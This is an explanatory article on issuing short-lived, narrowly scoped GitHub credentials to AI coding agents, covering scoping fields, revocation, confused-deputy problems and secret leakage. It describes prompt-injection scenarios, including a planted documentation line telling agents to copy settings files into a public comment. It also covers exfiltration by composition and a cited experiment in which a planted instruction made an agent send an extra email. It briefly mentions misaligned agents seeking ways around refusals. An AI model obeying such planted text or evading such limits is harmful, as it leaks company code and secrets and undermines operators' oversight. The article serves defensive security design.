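# Per-session, read-only repository credentials for AI agents

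## Why an agent's access to code needs limits

Per-session, read-only repository credentials are short-lived access keys for AI coding agents. An AI coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that works on software by reading files, running commands and choosing its next step from the results. The code is usually stored on a hosting service such as GitHub, which gives private code only to people and programs with a valid credential. For each task, the agent's operator obtains a new credential that allows the agent only to read one project and expires after about an hour. The common alternative is to let every agent use all the access that a company has given one piece of software, whatever the task.

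For example, a developer at a company that sells subscriptions might give an agent the small task of finding out why a test of the payment code passed on Monday but fails on Tuesday. The agent's run, from start to shutdown, is one session. It takes place in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the company's other machines. The agent has to read the test, the code it tests and the latest changes to both, and it will probably run the test a few times. It then writes a paragraph telling the developer that somebody changed how the code rounds fractions of a cent and that the test still checks for the old rounding.

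The agent doesn't need to change the company's shared copy of the code to do that job. It also doesn't need access to the company's other projects, unless the payment code uses a library stored elsewhere, which does happen. But the credential largely determines what the agent could do if something went wrong.

### What the credential opens

The payment code is in a repository, which holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. The repository belongs to the company's organisation, which is GitHub's term for a shared account where many people work across many projects. This organisation might own two hundred repositories, including the customer website, the scripts that put new versions into production, and a prototype that nobody has touched for years but whose settings file still contains a database password.

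The agent uses a token to copy the payment repository into its sandbox. A token is a string of characters that proves to a service what the software may do. It takes the place of a password and, like a password, works for anyone who has it. Its scope is the set of repositories and actions it is valid for.

The developer could give the agent a personal access token, which she creates herself and which carries some or all of her own rights. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two kinds. The older "classic" kind reaches every repository its owner can reach, so a developer with access to ninety repositories would give the agent access to all ninety just to have one test explained. The newer "fine-grained" kind lets her choose the repositories and the permissions, and GitHub recommends it where possible. In an organisation, fine-grained tokens can last up to 366 days by default,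 according to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*, and classic tokens need not expire at all. The developer also has to create each token herself, and GitHub allows her only 50 fine-grained ones, so a busy developer could hardly make a new one for every session.

GitHub encourages people to use GitHub Apps for automated work. A GitHub App is registered software that acts on GitHub under its own identity and, according to GitHub, can do so independently of any user. It starts with no permissions, and its developer chooses which ones to request. An organisation gives the app access by installing it. GitHub displays the permissions the app wants, and the person installing it grants them and specifies which repositories the app may reach. The 2021 version of GitHub's *Reviewing your organization's installed integrations* shows a settings page with a choice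 between "All repositories" and "Only select repositories". Choosing "All repositories" creates an organisation-wide installation, which is an understandable choice because the administrator doesn't have to return to the settings every time a new project starts.

The app can then obtain installation tokens, which last an hour, with all of the installation's access or only part of it. A session token is an installation token issued for one session and narrowed to what that session needs. According to GitHub, whether a request made with an installation token succeeds depends only on the app's permissions, whereas a request made on behalf of a signed-in user also depends on that user's permissions. So if the token isn't narrowed, a contractor who has access to only the payment repository can question an agent that can read all two hundred, and nothing checks the contractor's permissions unless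 the agent service does.

### Least privilege, and why people got roles instead

Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of rights needed to complete the job. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) traces its formal statement to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. The principle's first purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when they want to know which one misused a right.

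Companies have rarely applied the rule to employees task by task, and instead attach rights to jobs. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) formalised this practice. An administrator defines a role, such as bank teller or pharmacist, and lists the operations that belong to it. After that, the administrator mostly moves people in and out of roles. The model's central condition is that a person *s* can carry out an operation *t* only if *t* is in TA(AR(*s*)), where AR(*s*) is the role the person is currently using and TA is the set of operations authorised for that role. The condition doesn't include the task, so a pharmacist who needs to fill one prescription can fill all the others too.

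Assigning permissions by role was a sensible trade-off for people, because the duties of a job change slowly while staff come and go. An administrator can deal with a new hire by adding one name to an existing role. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought roles "the only logical choice" where turnover is high. Their employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says in *Role Based Access Control* that setting permissions separately for each user is expensive and prone to error. It cites an estimate that most users in enterprises of 500 or more were working under roles by 2010.

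Early advocates of role-based access control saw roles as a way to achieve least privilege. *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control* objects that in less precise systems, people in a job category may receive more rights than they need because tailoring access is difficult. Noyan now makes much the same objection to roles, arguing that companies settled for them because fitting a person's rights to each task would have taken too much time and coordination.

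Giving developers broad access to code also worked for a reason the formal model leaves out. A developer who can open two hundred repositories does not read them all, because she has no reason to and has other work to do, and she could lose her job for taking what she found. An agent can copy all of them in minutes, and a sentence in a file it reads may be enough to make it do so.

Choosing access rights for each task also takes less effort now. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read when the work begins, so Noyan argues that software can also choose the rights. In the failing-test example, the choice is trivial because the developer has named the repository. Many tasks are less clear about which repositories they require, and an agent given too little access will have to stop partway through.

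### Takeover, injection and plain error

The agent that is looking into the failing test could do harm in three quite different ways.

Someone else may take over the sandbox or obtain the token. To run the test, the agent installs the packages that the payment code depends on, and one of them may contain malicious code. That code can search the sandbox for a token and send it to an outsider, who can then use it from anywhere. This can happen without the language model's involvement, even while the model is working normally on its task.

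Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. It can misdirect an agent even when the sandbox is secure and the token hasn't leaked. Suppose the agent opens the documentation of a public currency package, where somebody has planted a line telling agents to copy the settings files from all other repositories into a public comment before debugging any rounding error. A developer would find that instruction bizarre, but the model receives both the developer's request and the planted line as text, and it may act on both.

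This problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true story" of an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use, and staff had let it write to any file in its home directory so that it could save them. That directory also held the company's billing records. A user gave the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write there.

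Hardy found no faulty line in the code, which had been correct until the staff added the extra right. The compiler "serves two masters" because it drew some authority from the user and some from the staff, and it could not indicate which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own rights for someone who lacks them. Hardy considered obvious patches, such as a check for forbidden file names, but they would block legitimate requests or need revision whenever somebody added another sensitive file. Hardy preferred the capability, an unforgeable pass that both identifies one file and permits its use. The compiler would hold one pass for the statistics and receive another from the user for the debugging output.

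*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of Hardy's problem, in which untrusted content steers an agent that has the authority of the person who set the task. The paper points out that using an agent splits the roles among several parties: the developer makes the request, the model picks the action, other software may hold the credential, and GitHub receives a call that looks like any other. The agent also needs permission to read the services it consults, and strangers can leave text for it in those same services.

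Finally, the agent can go wrong on its own. It might decide that a test is out of date, delete it, and send the deletion to the shared repository. Or it might mistake one repository for another with a similar name. Noyan's threat model also includes the misaligned agent, whose aims differ from those its operator intended. This problem is harder to deal with because a misaligned agent might look for a way around a refusal, while a mistaken one would report it and stop.

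### Why the limit belongs with the code host

The easiest precaution is a line in the prompt telling the agent to read only the payment repository and change nothing. The line is worth writing, and it probably prevents some mistakes. But it works only if the model gives it more weight than everything else in its context and applies it correctly. It does nothing to stop a thief who has a copy of the token. An attacker can also inject text that contradicts it, and can keep rewording that text. Noyan notes that an attacker facing filters on an agent's inputs and outputs "needs only one phrasing the monitor misses", and this applies at least as well to a sentence in a prompt. Even an agent that nobody has misled has to judge what the line covers, such as whether a shared library is part of the payment repository.

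A limit in the token works differently because GitHub enforces it. If an app makes a request that its permissions don't cover, GitHub refuses it, normally with a 403 error. The check runs on GitHub's servers and considers only the token and the request, not what the agent has read or why it made the request. A thief, a misled agent and a mistaken agent therefore all get the same refusal. Noyan makes a stronger claim, that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its environment, however sophisticated its reasoning.

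That holds only if the sandbox contains neither a second, broader token nor the app's private key, the long-lived secret the app uses to obtain new tokens. The limit also doesn't protect the code the agent is allowed to read. An agent with access to the payment code can leak it through any outbound channel, meaning any route by which data can leave the session, such as a web request or a public comment.

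Surapani and colleagues propose stricter control than a session token provides. They distinguish holding a valid credential from being authorised to take a particular action, and they want a decision on every action instead of broad trust at the start. A session token is cruder because its scope is set once, at the start, and every action within that scope is allowed. Still, GitHub can check a request only against what the token permits, so a narrow token keeps the agent's access closer to what the developer asked for.

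The per-session token limits what can go wrong in the failing-test example in three ways. It covers only one repository, so it gives no access to the production scripts or the forgotten password. It is read-only, so GitHub will reject an attempt to delete the test from the shared copy. It expires within about an hour, so a thief can use it only until then.

The practical value of those limits is harder to judge, and the evidence is uneven. Technical documentation describes what GitHub says it will refuse. Readers can infer from that design what a thief or a misled agent could still do, but not how often it happens. The published practices of agent services indicate which limits companies apply today. Controlled experiments measure how well a narrowed set of rights fits a task, though the tasks are sometimes invented. Demonstrations by security researchers prove that an attack works against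 a particular system, but don't show how common it is. Records of tokens in use, and of stolen ones, come closest to measuring actual losses, where such records have been kept and published.

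## How a session token is issued and what GitHub enforces

When the developer hands over the failing payment test, the issuing service, not the agent, obtains access to the code. This trusted service runs outside the agent's sandbox, holds the GitHub App's private key and requests session tokens. The developer has named the payment repository, so before the agent starts, the service can determine which repository to request access to.

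### From private key to session token

The service first proves which app it is acting for by signing a short statement, called a JSON web token (JWT), with the private key. According to GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)*, the JWT must contain the time of writing, an expiry time and the app's ID. The signature uses RS256, so only the private key can produce it, and GitHub checks it with the matching public key, which it finds using the app's ID. The expiry time can be at most ten minutes ahead, and GitHub recommends dating the JWT 60 seconds in the past in case the service's clock and GitHub's disagree.

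The JWT identifies the app but not a repository or task, so the same JWT can be used to request the narrowest or the broadest token.

Next, the service needs the installation's ID, because an app has a separate installation on each account that installs it. The service can look up the ID by the repository's name. If a GitHub event started the session, GitHub's message about the event also includes the ID.

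The service then sends the JWT to the installation's `access_tokens` endpoint, the address at which GitHub exchanges JWTs for installation tokens. For the failing test, the body of the request could be this short:

```json
{
  "repositories": ["payments"],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "read",
    "metadata": "read"
  }
}
```

The `repositories` field lists the repositories by name. It doesn't need the company's name, because the installation already belongs to one account. The service can instead send numeric IDs in the `repository_ids` field, which is a little safer because names can change. GitHub advises apps to store IDs for that reason. If the company renamed the payment repository and somebody later started another project under the old name, a service that had stored the name would request a token for the wrong repository.

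The `contents` permission covers the files, the recorded changes, the branches (parallel versions of the code) and the releases. When it is set to `read`, the agent can copy all of these but can't change them. GitHub doesn't divide the permission further, so the agent also gets the whole history, including files deleted years ago. GitHub has a separate permission for a single file, but an agent that has to run a test needs more than one file.

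The `metadata` permission lets the agent search repositories, list the people who work on them and read basic facts about them. GitHub documents dozens of other permissions that the request could name, such as those for bug reports, stored secrets and repository settings. Without the `issues` permission, the agent can't read a bug report about the failing test in this private repository, so the developer would have to paste it in or the service would have to add `"issues": "read"` to the request.

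One set of permissions applies to every repository in the request. Suppose a later task requires the agent to change the payment code but only read a shared library. A single token with write access would let the agent change both, so the service must issue two tokens.

GitHub returns the token, its expiry time one hour later, and the permissions and repositories it covers. The agent can use the token as a password when it copies the repository. In GitHub's example, the token is part of the address in the copy command. Git, the program that does the copying, saves that address, token included, in a settings file inside the copy, where any program the agent runs can read it.

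When a token expires after an hour, GitHub answers requests with a 401 error, so a longer session needs another token. GitHub's Octokit software kits can request replacements automatically, but they need the app's credentials, and running a kit inside the sandbox would put the private key next to the agent. It is safer for the issuing service to stay outside the sandbox and repeat its original request. Automatic renewal extends access beyond the hour, so an attacker who controls a six-hour session can access that one repository for all six hours.

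### The installation is both the ceiling and the default

The service can request a token only for repositories and permissions that the installation covers. Write permission includes read permission, so if the app can read and write code in all two hundred of the company's repositories, the service can request a read-only token for the payment repository. It can't request permission to delete repositories, which the company never granted, or access to code in another company's account.

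The company controls most of that upper limit. If the app's developer adds a permission, each account's owner has to approve it, and until then the installation keeps its old permissions. The list of repositories is easier to extend. On October 13, GitHub (2026) began letting repository administrators add their repositories to an app with organisation-level access once an organisation owner has approved the app.

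Both fields in the request are optional. If the service omits the repository list, the token covers all two hundred repositories. If it omits the permissions, the token carries every permission the installation has. A request with neither field produces the broad token that session tokens are meant to replace.

This default makes excess access hard to notice. If the service requests too little access, GitHub refuses something the agent needs and somebody investigates, but if a bug drops the `repositories` field, every task still works, including some that used to fail. The operator can guard against this by making the service reject any request that lacks `repositories` or `permissions` and check that GitHub's reply matches what it requested.

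A session token is an ordinary installation token requested with two optional fields filled in. The app keeps its broad grant, so the issuing service could still use the same key to obtain an unrestricted token. A company that installs an outside vendor's agent app on every repository is trusting the vendor to narrow each request.

The company can rely less on that trust by selecting fewer repositories for the installation. The October release also included a permission that lets a program add and remove an installation's repositories, so the company could keep the selection up to date automatically. Customers with an enterprise account, which groups several organisations, can also check on the vendor using an exportable inventory that GitHub (2026) introduced on September 21. It lists the credentials that can access the enterprise, including installation tokens, with their permissions, expiry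 dates and target organisations or repositories. But session tokens last only an hour, so an occasional export would probably include very few of them.

### What the private key opens

The private key gives access to every account on which the app is installed. If the payment company built its own app and installed it only in its own organisation, the key gives access to that organisation alone, whereas the key to a vendor's app installed by a thousand companies gives access to all of them. Someone who has the key can get around the one-hour limit on tokens by requesting new ones. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the keys never expire and that tokens requested with a stolen key are indistinguishable from the app's own.

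GitHub suggests storing the key in a vault, a service built to guard secrets, and making the key sign-only. The issuing service can then send each JWT to the vault and get back a signature, but can't read the key. GitHub considers it less secure to store the key in an environment variable, which is a setting that a running program can read. An intruder who got into that environment could copy the key and keep acting as the app from elsewhere.

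Unless something checks the dates before signing, an intruder who controls the issuing service could get a sign-only vault to sign JWTs dated for next week. Those JWTs should become usable when their dates arrive, even if the company has removed the intruder by then. The company should therefore replace the key after a break-in, even though nobody could have copied it. Stealing a single, correctly dated JWT is much less serious, because the thief has at most ten minutes to exchange it, and the last token obtained that way expires within seventy minutes of the signature.

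GitHub also tells developers never to ship the key with software that runs on a user's device. So an agent on the developer's laptop should get its session tokens from a service running elsewhere rather than issue them itself. The long-lived key may eventually become unnecessary. In the October 13 announcement, GitHub mentioned planned "workload federation" features. The term usually means that software proves its identity through the platform it runs on, without a stored key.

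### Early revocation and the 2026 token format

If the agent explains the failing test in ten minutes, its token remains valid for another fifty minutes. The issuing service can revoke it sooner by sending GitHub a deletion request, an option GitHub introduced in January 2020. The request must be authenticated with that token, because GitHub revokes whichever installation token authenticates the request.

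The service therefore has to keep a copy of each token it hands out. The sandbox could instead revoke the token before shutting down, but an attacker who controls the sandbox could skip that step. A service without a copy can still suspend the installation, but that blocks the app from the whole account and interrupts every other agent working for the company.

Someone who finds a leaked session token can't report it through GitHub's public revocation service, because it is an installation token. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* lists the kinds of token the service accepts, which include personal access tokens and the tokens apps use on behalf of individual users, but not installation tokens. GitHub automatically revokes GitHub App tokens pushed to a public repository. A token leaked on a forum works until it expires or the app's operator learns of the leak and revokes it.

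On April 27 this year, GitHub (2026) began introducing a "stateless" format for installation tokens. The old tokens were 40-character strings that carried no readable information. The new ones are about 520 characters long, and each contains a JWT that GitHub signs, with details of the app and the installation. This JWT is separate from the ten-minute one that the issuing service signs at the start of the chain. In a stateless design, a server can check a token from its signature and contents without looking up a stored record.

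On October 2, GitHub (2026) announced that the rollout was complete and that issuing and checking tokens had become faster. Apps could ask for the old format until November 30. GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines, isn't affected.

Stateless tokens can make revocation harder. If a server accepts every token that has a valid signature and hasn't expired, its operator can't cancel one by deleting a record. The server also has to check a list of revoked tokens. In its October announcement, GitHub confirmed that the permissions, the repository limits, the one-hour expiry and the endpoint for requesting tokens are unchanged, but it didn't mention revocation. In July, midway through the rollout, GitHub was still telling developers that a revoked token "is invalidated and cannot be used", with no exception for the new format.

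Revocation therefore most likely works as before. An operator who depends on it can check by revoking a token and then trying to use it, repeating the attempt over a few minutes to detect any delay.

The new format could also expose tokens in logs. Agent services often record the commands an agent runs and their output, and use a filter to blank out anything that looks like a token. A filter for the old format might look for the prefix `ghs_` followed by 36 letters or digits. It would miss the new tokens because they have an underscore soon after the prefix, following the app's ID, so the complete token could end up in the log. GitHub advises developers to check such filters.

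### Whose rights the agent uses

An app can also act for a particular user with a user access token. If the app can change a repository but the user can only read it, the token gives read-only access. An installation token's access does not depend on the user's rights.

Inside a company, that difference can make the agent a confused deputy even when its token is very narrow. Suppose a contractor who has access only to the payment repository asks the agent how the payroll code calculates bonuses. The issuing service takes the repository from the request and issues a read-only token for the payroll repository alone. GitHub lets the agent read that repository because the app is installed there. The agent then explains the bonus rules to the contractor, who isn't allowed to open the file that contains them.

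The agent used the app's authority for a person who lacked it, much as Hardy's compiler did with the billing file. This happened without prompt injection or theft, and the token was no broader than the task required. Narrowing a token to the task doesn't establish that the person who set the task was entitled to the result.

GitHub says that an app acting on behalf of a user should always use a user access token, because otherwise the app might let people see or do things they shouldn't. The operator can narrow these tokens too, using a GitHub endpoint that takes a user access token and returns one limited to chosen repositories and permissions. GitHub then enforces the limits of the app, the user and the task, whereas a session token reflects only those of the app and the task.

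User access tokens have drawbacks for agents, though. They last eight hours by default, and the refresh token used to get new ones lasts six months, so the refresh token has to stay out of the sandbox. User access tokens also require a user, and nobody may be signed in when a failed overnight test starts a session.

Since October 27, GitHub has allowed unattended services and agents to send requests to Copilot, its AI assistant, with an installation token and no signed-in user (GitHub, 2026). The change doesn't affect access to repositories.

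An operator who prefers installation tokens can have the issuing service check, before it requests a token, that the person may read the repository. This check would have stopped the contractor. However, it relies on the operator's code being correct, and its result can go out of date. If the company removes a developer's access halfway through a session, the token continues to work until it expires or the service revokes it. GitHub tells app developers to check people's memberships and access routinely. The service should also record who started each session, because GitHub attributes what an agent does with an installation token to the app alone.

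| Credential | What its holder can do | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Act as the app on every account where it is installed | Until someone deletes it |
| JWT signed by the app | Request installation tokens | At most 10 minutes |
| Installation token, not narrowed | Use everything the installation allows | 1 hour |
| Session token | Use the chosen permissions on the chosen repositories | 1 hour |
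| User access token | Do what both the app and the user may do | 8 hours by default |
| Refresh token | Obtain new user access tokens | 6 months |

### Pressure towards broader tokens

GitHub's advice on caching makes broad tokens more attractive. GitHub tells developers to cache tokens (store and reuse them until they expire) because an app runs faster when it requests fewer new ones. This suits an app that does the same job all day. But if an agent service caches one token per company, a token for the payment repository won't work when the next session concerns the website. A token for all two hundred repositories works for both. The service would need only one of these broad tokens an hour for the whole company, while 300 sessions in that hour would need at least 300 session tokens.

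If two sessions that need exactly the same access shared one narrow token, a leak from one would expose the other, and revoking the token when the first session ended would cut off the second. Issuing a new token for each session avoids both problems but takes an extra request. That request is probably short compared with the minutes an agent spends on a task, and GitHub's faster stateless format should shorten it further.

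Documentation for a version of GitHub Enterprise Server that GitHub discontinued on April 23, 2026 gives administrators a weaker reason to install an app on every repository. It warns that each permission and repository requested makes a token more complex, and that GitHub may reject a request that is too complex. It suggests requesting fewer permissions, requesting fewer repositories, or installing the app on every repository in the organisation. An administrator in a hurry might well choose the last. GitHub's current instructions for its public site don't include this passage. Such a limit is unlikely to affect a request for one repository and two permissions, but it would matter more for an agent that works across hundreds of repositories at once.

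### Personal access tokens and GitLab

A fine-grained personal access token can be as narrow as a session token, and the contractor couldn't use one to reach the payroll code, because it carries only its creator's rights. It also involves no app key that could produce more tokens. But a person has to create it, and GitHub recommends an expiry date but doesn't require one, though it revokes personal access tokens unused for a year. GitHub also says an app should never authenticate with a personal access token.

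GitLab's project access token is a near equivalent. Each token belongs to a single project, and its creator can limit it to reading the code. But it expires on a calendar date, so an operator who wants it to stop working after an hour has to revoke it.

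## What narrowing removes and what it cannot

Suppose a larger company with 400 repositories has the same trouble with a payment test. An administrator has installed an agent app on all 400 with permission to read and write code, but the agent only needs to read one. This hypothetical example lets us work out what each limit in a session token achieves.

| | Installation token, not narrowed | Session token |
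|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All 400 | One |
| Actions | Read and change code | Read code |
| Lifetime | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| What the issuing service still holds | The private key, which can obtain any token the installation allows | The same private key |

Narrowing removes the token's access to 399 repositories and all its write permissions. It doesn't shorten the token's life, because GitHub sets broad and narrowed tokens alike to expire after an hour. A company gets shorter-lived tokens only if its agents previously used long-lived personal access tokens.

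The issuing service holds the same key whether it issues broad or narrow tokens, so narrowing limits only the damage from what goes wrong inside a sandbox or from a token that leaks out of one.

### One repository instead of 400

Someone who steals the session token gets the payment code. Whether they get anything else depends largely on whether the repository contains a working password or key. If each of the 400 repositories independently has a 5% chance of containing one, the chance that at least one of *n* repositories does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5% for one repository and about 40% for ten. For all 400, the chance that none contains a working password or key is about one in 800 million.

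The broad token almost certainly exposes a working credential, and on average about twenty of the repositories it opens would contain one. The session token has a 5% chance of exposing at least one.

The 5% figure is made up. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025 contained at least one secret (a password, key or token written into the files), against 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so it has an interest in high numbers, but it plausibly attributes the gap to developers taking less care in repositories they think outsiders will never see.

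Many of those secrets no longer work. Security engineer Luke Marshall scanned more than 5.6 million public GitLab repositories and found 17,430 secrets that he could confirm were live, according to CyberInsider's *Massive GitLab scan finds 17000 valid secrets in public repositories*. At most, about 0.3% of the repositories contained a confirmed live secret.

| Chance that a repository holds a secret | One repository | Ten | All 400 |
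|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (live secrets, public GitLab code) | 0.3% | 3% | About 70% |
| 5% (invented) | 5% | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| 32.2% (all secrets, internal code) | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

The rate for a company's private code is probably between the top and bottom rows. Public code is a poor guide to private code, and a scanner can confirm only the kinds of secrets it has a test for. In GitGuardian's data, 46% of critical secrets had no automatic test. If the true rate is near the bottom row, a token narrowed to one repository still gives an attacker almost a one-in-three chance of finding a secret, though a broad token would expose 400 times as many repositories containing secrets on average.

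The formula also assumes independence, but real secrets cluster. When GitHub scanned its own repositories, about 15,000 in all, it received more than 20,000 alerts, and roughly 18,000 of them came from five repositories. All the secrets in those five were inactive, and many were fakes for testing GitHub's scanner. Clustering lowers the figures for ten and 400 repositories because fewer repositories contain secrets. It doesn't change the 5% for a single repository picked at random, but agents' tasks aren't picked at random, and a payment repository may well be more likely than most to contain a key.

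Narrowing an agent's access does not protect a secret that is also stored somewhere the agent can read. If the same database password is in the payment code and the production scripts, an agent that can read only the payment code still gets the password. Duplicated secrets made up 15.6% of the security policy breaches that GitGuardian tracked among its customers.

The choice of permissions matters as well as the choice of repository. GitHub's staff also found secrets in support tickets, incident notes and wiki pages that people had pasted while trying to fix something. If a service lets the agent read bug reports so that it can see what somebody wrote about the failing test, the agent can also read any credentials people left in those reports.

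### What a read-only token still allows

A read-only token protects the shared copy from changes. It also closes one outbound channel, because the agent can't use the token to post the code in a public comment.

A read-only token doesn't stop the agent from copying code. The agent has to copy the payment code into its sandbox to do the job, and a program there can send that copy out in a web request. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates agents separately on what they can do and on the sensitivity of the data they can see. An agent that only retrieves information ranks lower for actions than one that can also change files or run commands. A read-only token lowers the agent's rating for actions on GitHub, but the payment code is just as sensitive. The agent can also still run commands in its sandbox, as it must to run the test.

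GitHub cannot detect the leak from the request it receives. Copying the payment repository is allowed, and the sandbox may also allow a web request to a site that hosts packages. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) describes this as exfiltration by composition, where each action satisfies the policy but the combination is a breach.

Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. They treat control over who can open a document and control over where its information goes as separate mechanisms. Surapani and colleagues likewise keep two graphs, one showing who delegated authority to whom and the other showing where content came from and where it can flow. A token's scope belongs to the first graph, so the operator has to restrict the flow of content by other means, such as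 the sandbox's network rules.

### An hour is long enough

Suppose the payment repository and its history take up 200 megabytes, and the connection carries 20 megabytes per second. A thief with the token could copy everything in ten seconds, less than 0.3% of the token's 3,600-second lifetime, and would still have the copy after the token expired. A much shorter lifetime wouldn't prevent this, because the agent needs the same ten seconds to make its own copy.

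The hour is a slightly greater obstacle to a thief with the broad token. At 200 megabytes each, 400 repositories total 80 gigabytes, which would take 67 minutes to download over one such connection, or under 17 minutes over four. Techzine reports that Marshall's GitLab scan ran a thousand processes at once, cost about $770 and finished in just over 24 hours. That works out at roughly 65 repositories a second. At that rate, 400 repositories would take about six seconds and cost five or six cents, although a company's repositories are probably larger than the average public one and GitHub limits how fast software can make requests.

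*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) makes the usual argument for short-lived tokens, that even a successful prompt injection leaves the attacker with a narrow time window and limited scope. Nearly all the protection against automated copying comes from the limited scope.

Expiry helps much more when time passes between the leak and the theft. A session token found in a log a week later is worthless, while a personal access token in the same log might work for months. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The oldest working secret that Marshall found had been in a repository's history since December 2009.

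Until it expires after an hour, a session token works for anyone who holds it, from any machine. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists this as a separate fault from excessive scope and long life. Even the narrowest possible token has this fault unless the company keeps it out of the sandbox or ties it to a particular machine.

The issuing service can also revoke the token before the hour is up. To explain the failing test, the agent copies the repository, reads the code, installs the packages, runs the test and writes its answer. It needs the token only to copy the repository. If the service revokes the token once the copy is finished, a malicious package that later searches the sandbox may find the token but can't use it.

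*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure rights that outlast their use. At each step of a task, it counts the rights an agent could use but doesn't need, then adds up the counts. Suppose a task has three steps, each requiring a different right. If the agent has all three rights throughout, it has two unnecessary ones at each step, for a total of six. If it receives each right when first needed and keeps it, the total is three. If each right also lapses when its step ends, the total is zero.

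Yu and colleagues applied the measure to twelve workflows they had constructed, each with four to seven steps. The averages were 26 for rights granted at the start, 13 for rights added as needed, and zero for rights that lapsed after each step. The zero was guaranteed because the simulation gave the system each step's requirements in advance. They also ran a small language model, Qwen2 7B, on one simulated email task, with a planted instruction to send a second email after the agent no longer needed its permission to send. The email went out in all nine attacked runs in which the permission persisted and in none of the three in which it had lapsed. The agent completed its assigned task every time. Because the test covered only one model and one task, it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't establish how well it would work elsewhere.

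By this measure, the payment agent would be able to read the repository for four of its five steps without needing to. But revoking the token early protects code less than revoking send permission protects an email account, because the payment code is already in the sandbox, where the malicious package can read it without a token. Early revocation does protect changes that developers make later, and it makes a leaked copy of the token useless.

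### How a read right can end in a write right

Suppose a developer pasted a classic personal access token into a script in the payment repository four years ago. She deleted the line the next day but forgot to revoke the token. The line is still in the repository's history, which the agent can read with its session token. Anyone who finds the old token can use it on GitHub with that token's permissions, not the session token's. If the developer can write to ninety repositories, so can the finder, and one of them might contain a cloud key that opens the production database.

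At no point has GitHub failed to enforce a limit. Each credential did what its owner allowed it to do.

Scope therefore understates what an agent could get at. An agent's reach is everything it can read or change, directly or by using what it has read. Let R₀ be everything the session token permits. Adding whatever the credentials in R₀ open gives R₁, and the same step repeats until a round adds nothing new. In the example, R₀ is read access to one repository, R₁ adds read and write access to ninety repositories, and R₂ adds the database. If the payment repository contains no usable credential, the process stops at R₀, and nothing in the code extends the agent's reach beyond its scope.

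A GitHub token found in a repository is likely to be much more powerful than the session token used to read that repository. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) found that 96% of the leaked GitHub tokens it examined had write access and 95% had full access to repositories. The sample comes from public leaks, and tokens in private code could differ.

The idea behind reach is older than AI agents. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro (2003) distinguish permission, which is what a program can do directly, from authority, which is the effects it can cause directly or through others. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but he has the authority to read it because Alice has permission and sends him copies. They think it unclear whether the classic principle of least privilege was meant to minimise permission or authority, and they call the difference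 "enormous".

Their other example shows why broad permissions are so common. The Unix command `cp` copies one file to another and receives only the files' names. Since a user might name any file, `cp` has to run with access to everything the user can open. A user can get the same result with `cat` by having the shell open the two files first and pass them to it, so that `cat` needs no other access. An agent with the broad token is like `cp`, while one with the session token is closer to `cat`, because the issuing service has determined which repository the task concerns before the agent starts.

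Even so, the issuing service sets only the permission. The resulting authority depends on what people have left in the repository over the years, which the service doesn't check when it fills in the two fields.

### Many sessions and long sessions

One stolen session token opens one repository, but an attacker may be able to compromise many sessions. Suppose a malicious version of a popular package gets into the company's projects, and every session that installs it sends the attacker a copy of its repository. If tasks fall at random across the 400 repositories, the expected number of different repositories copied after *s* sessions is 400 × (1 − (399/400)ˢ). That is 89 after 100 sessions, 253 after 400 and 367 after 1,000. At the invented 5% rate, the attacker needs only fourteen different repositories for a better than even chance of finding a working credential.

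Tasks concentrate on the busiest repositories, so the total would grow more slowly, though the busiest may also be the most valuable. Narrowing gives the company some time, because an attacker has to remain undetected through hundreds of sessions with session tokens, rather than compromise just one with the broad token. How much time depends on how heavily the company uses agents. At 300 sessions an hour, the first hundred take twenty minutes.

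Renewing the token for a long session gives an attacker more hours with the same repository, but after the first ten seconds the attacker gains only what developers add in the meantime. The risk grows if the service lets the agent request more repositories as it works. An agent might start with the payment code, ask for a shared library in the second hour and get the production scripts in the fourth. Even if the earlier tokens have expired by then, the sandbox still contains all three copies. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can outlast access to its source.

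Information can also carry over between sessions. Kim and colleagues distinguish memory that lasts for one session from memory that persists. If an agent keeps notes on the payment code and consults them the next day while working on the website, the website session has payment information that its token doesn't let it read from the repository. To keep sessions separate, the operator has to clear the sandbox and either clear the agent's memory or divide it by repository.

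### Parisel's theory of least autonomy

The risks discussed so far come from a single agent's token and what it can find. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege is also insufficient because companies review permissions one agent at a time, even though agents affect one another.

Parisel describes two ways a review of an agent's own permissions can mislead. In gatekeeping, an agent can't open sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it. In composition, what an agent can bring about also depends on the other agents it can influence. Parisel proposes limiting autonomy, which he defines as everything an agent could do directly or through the agents it influences.

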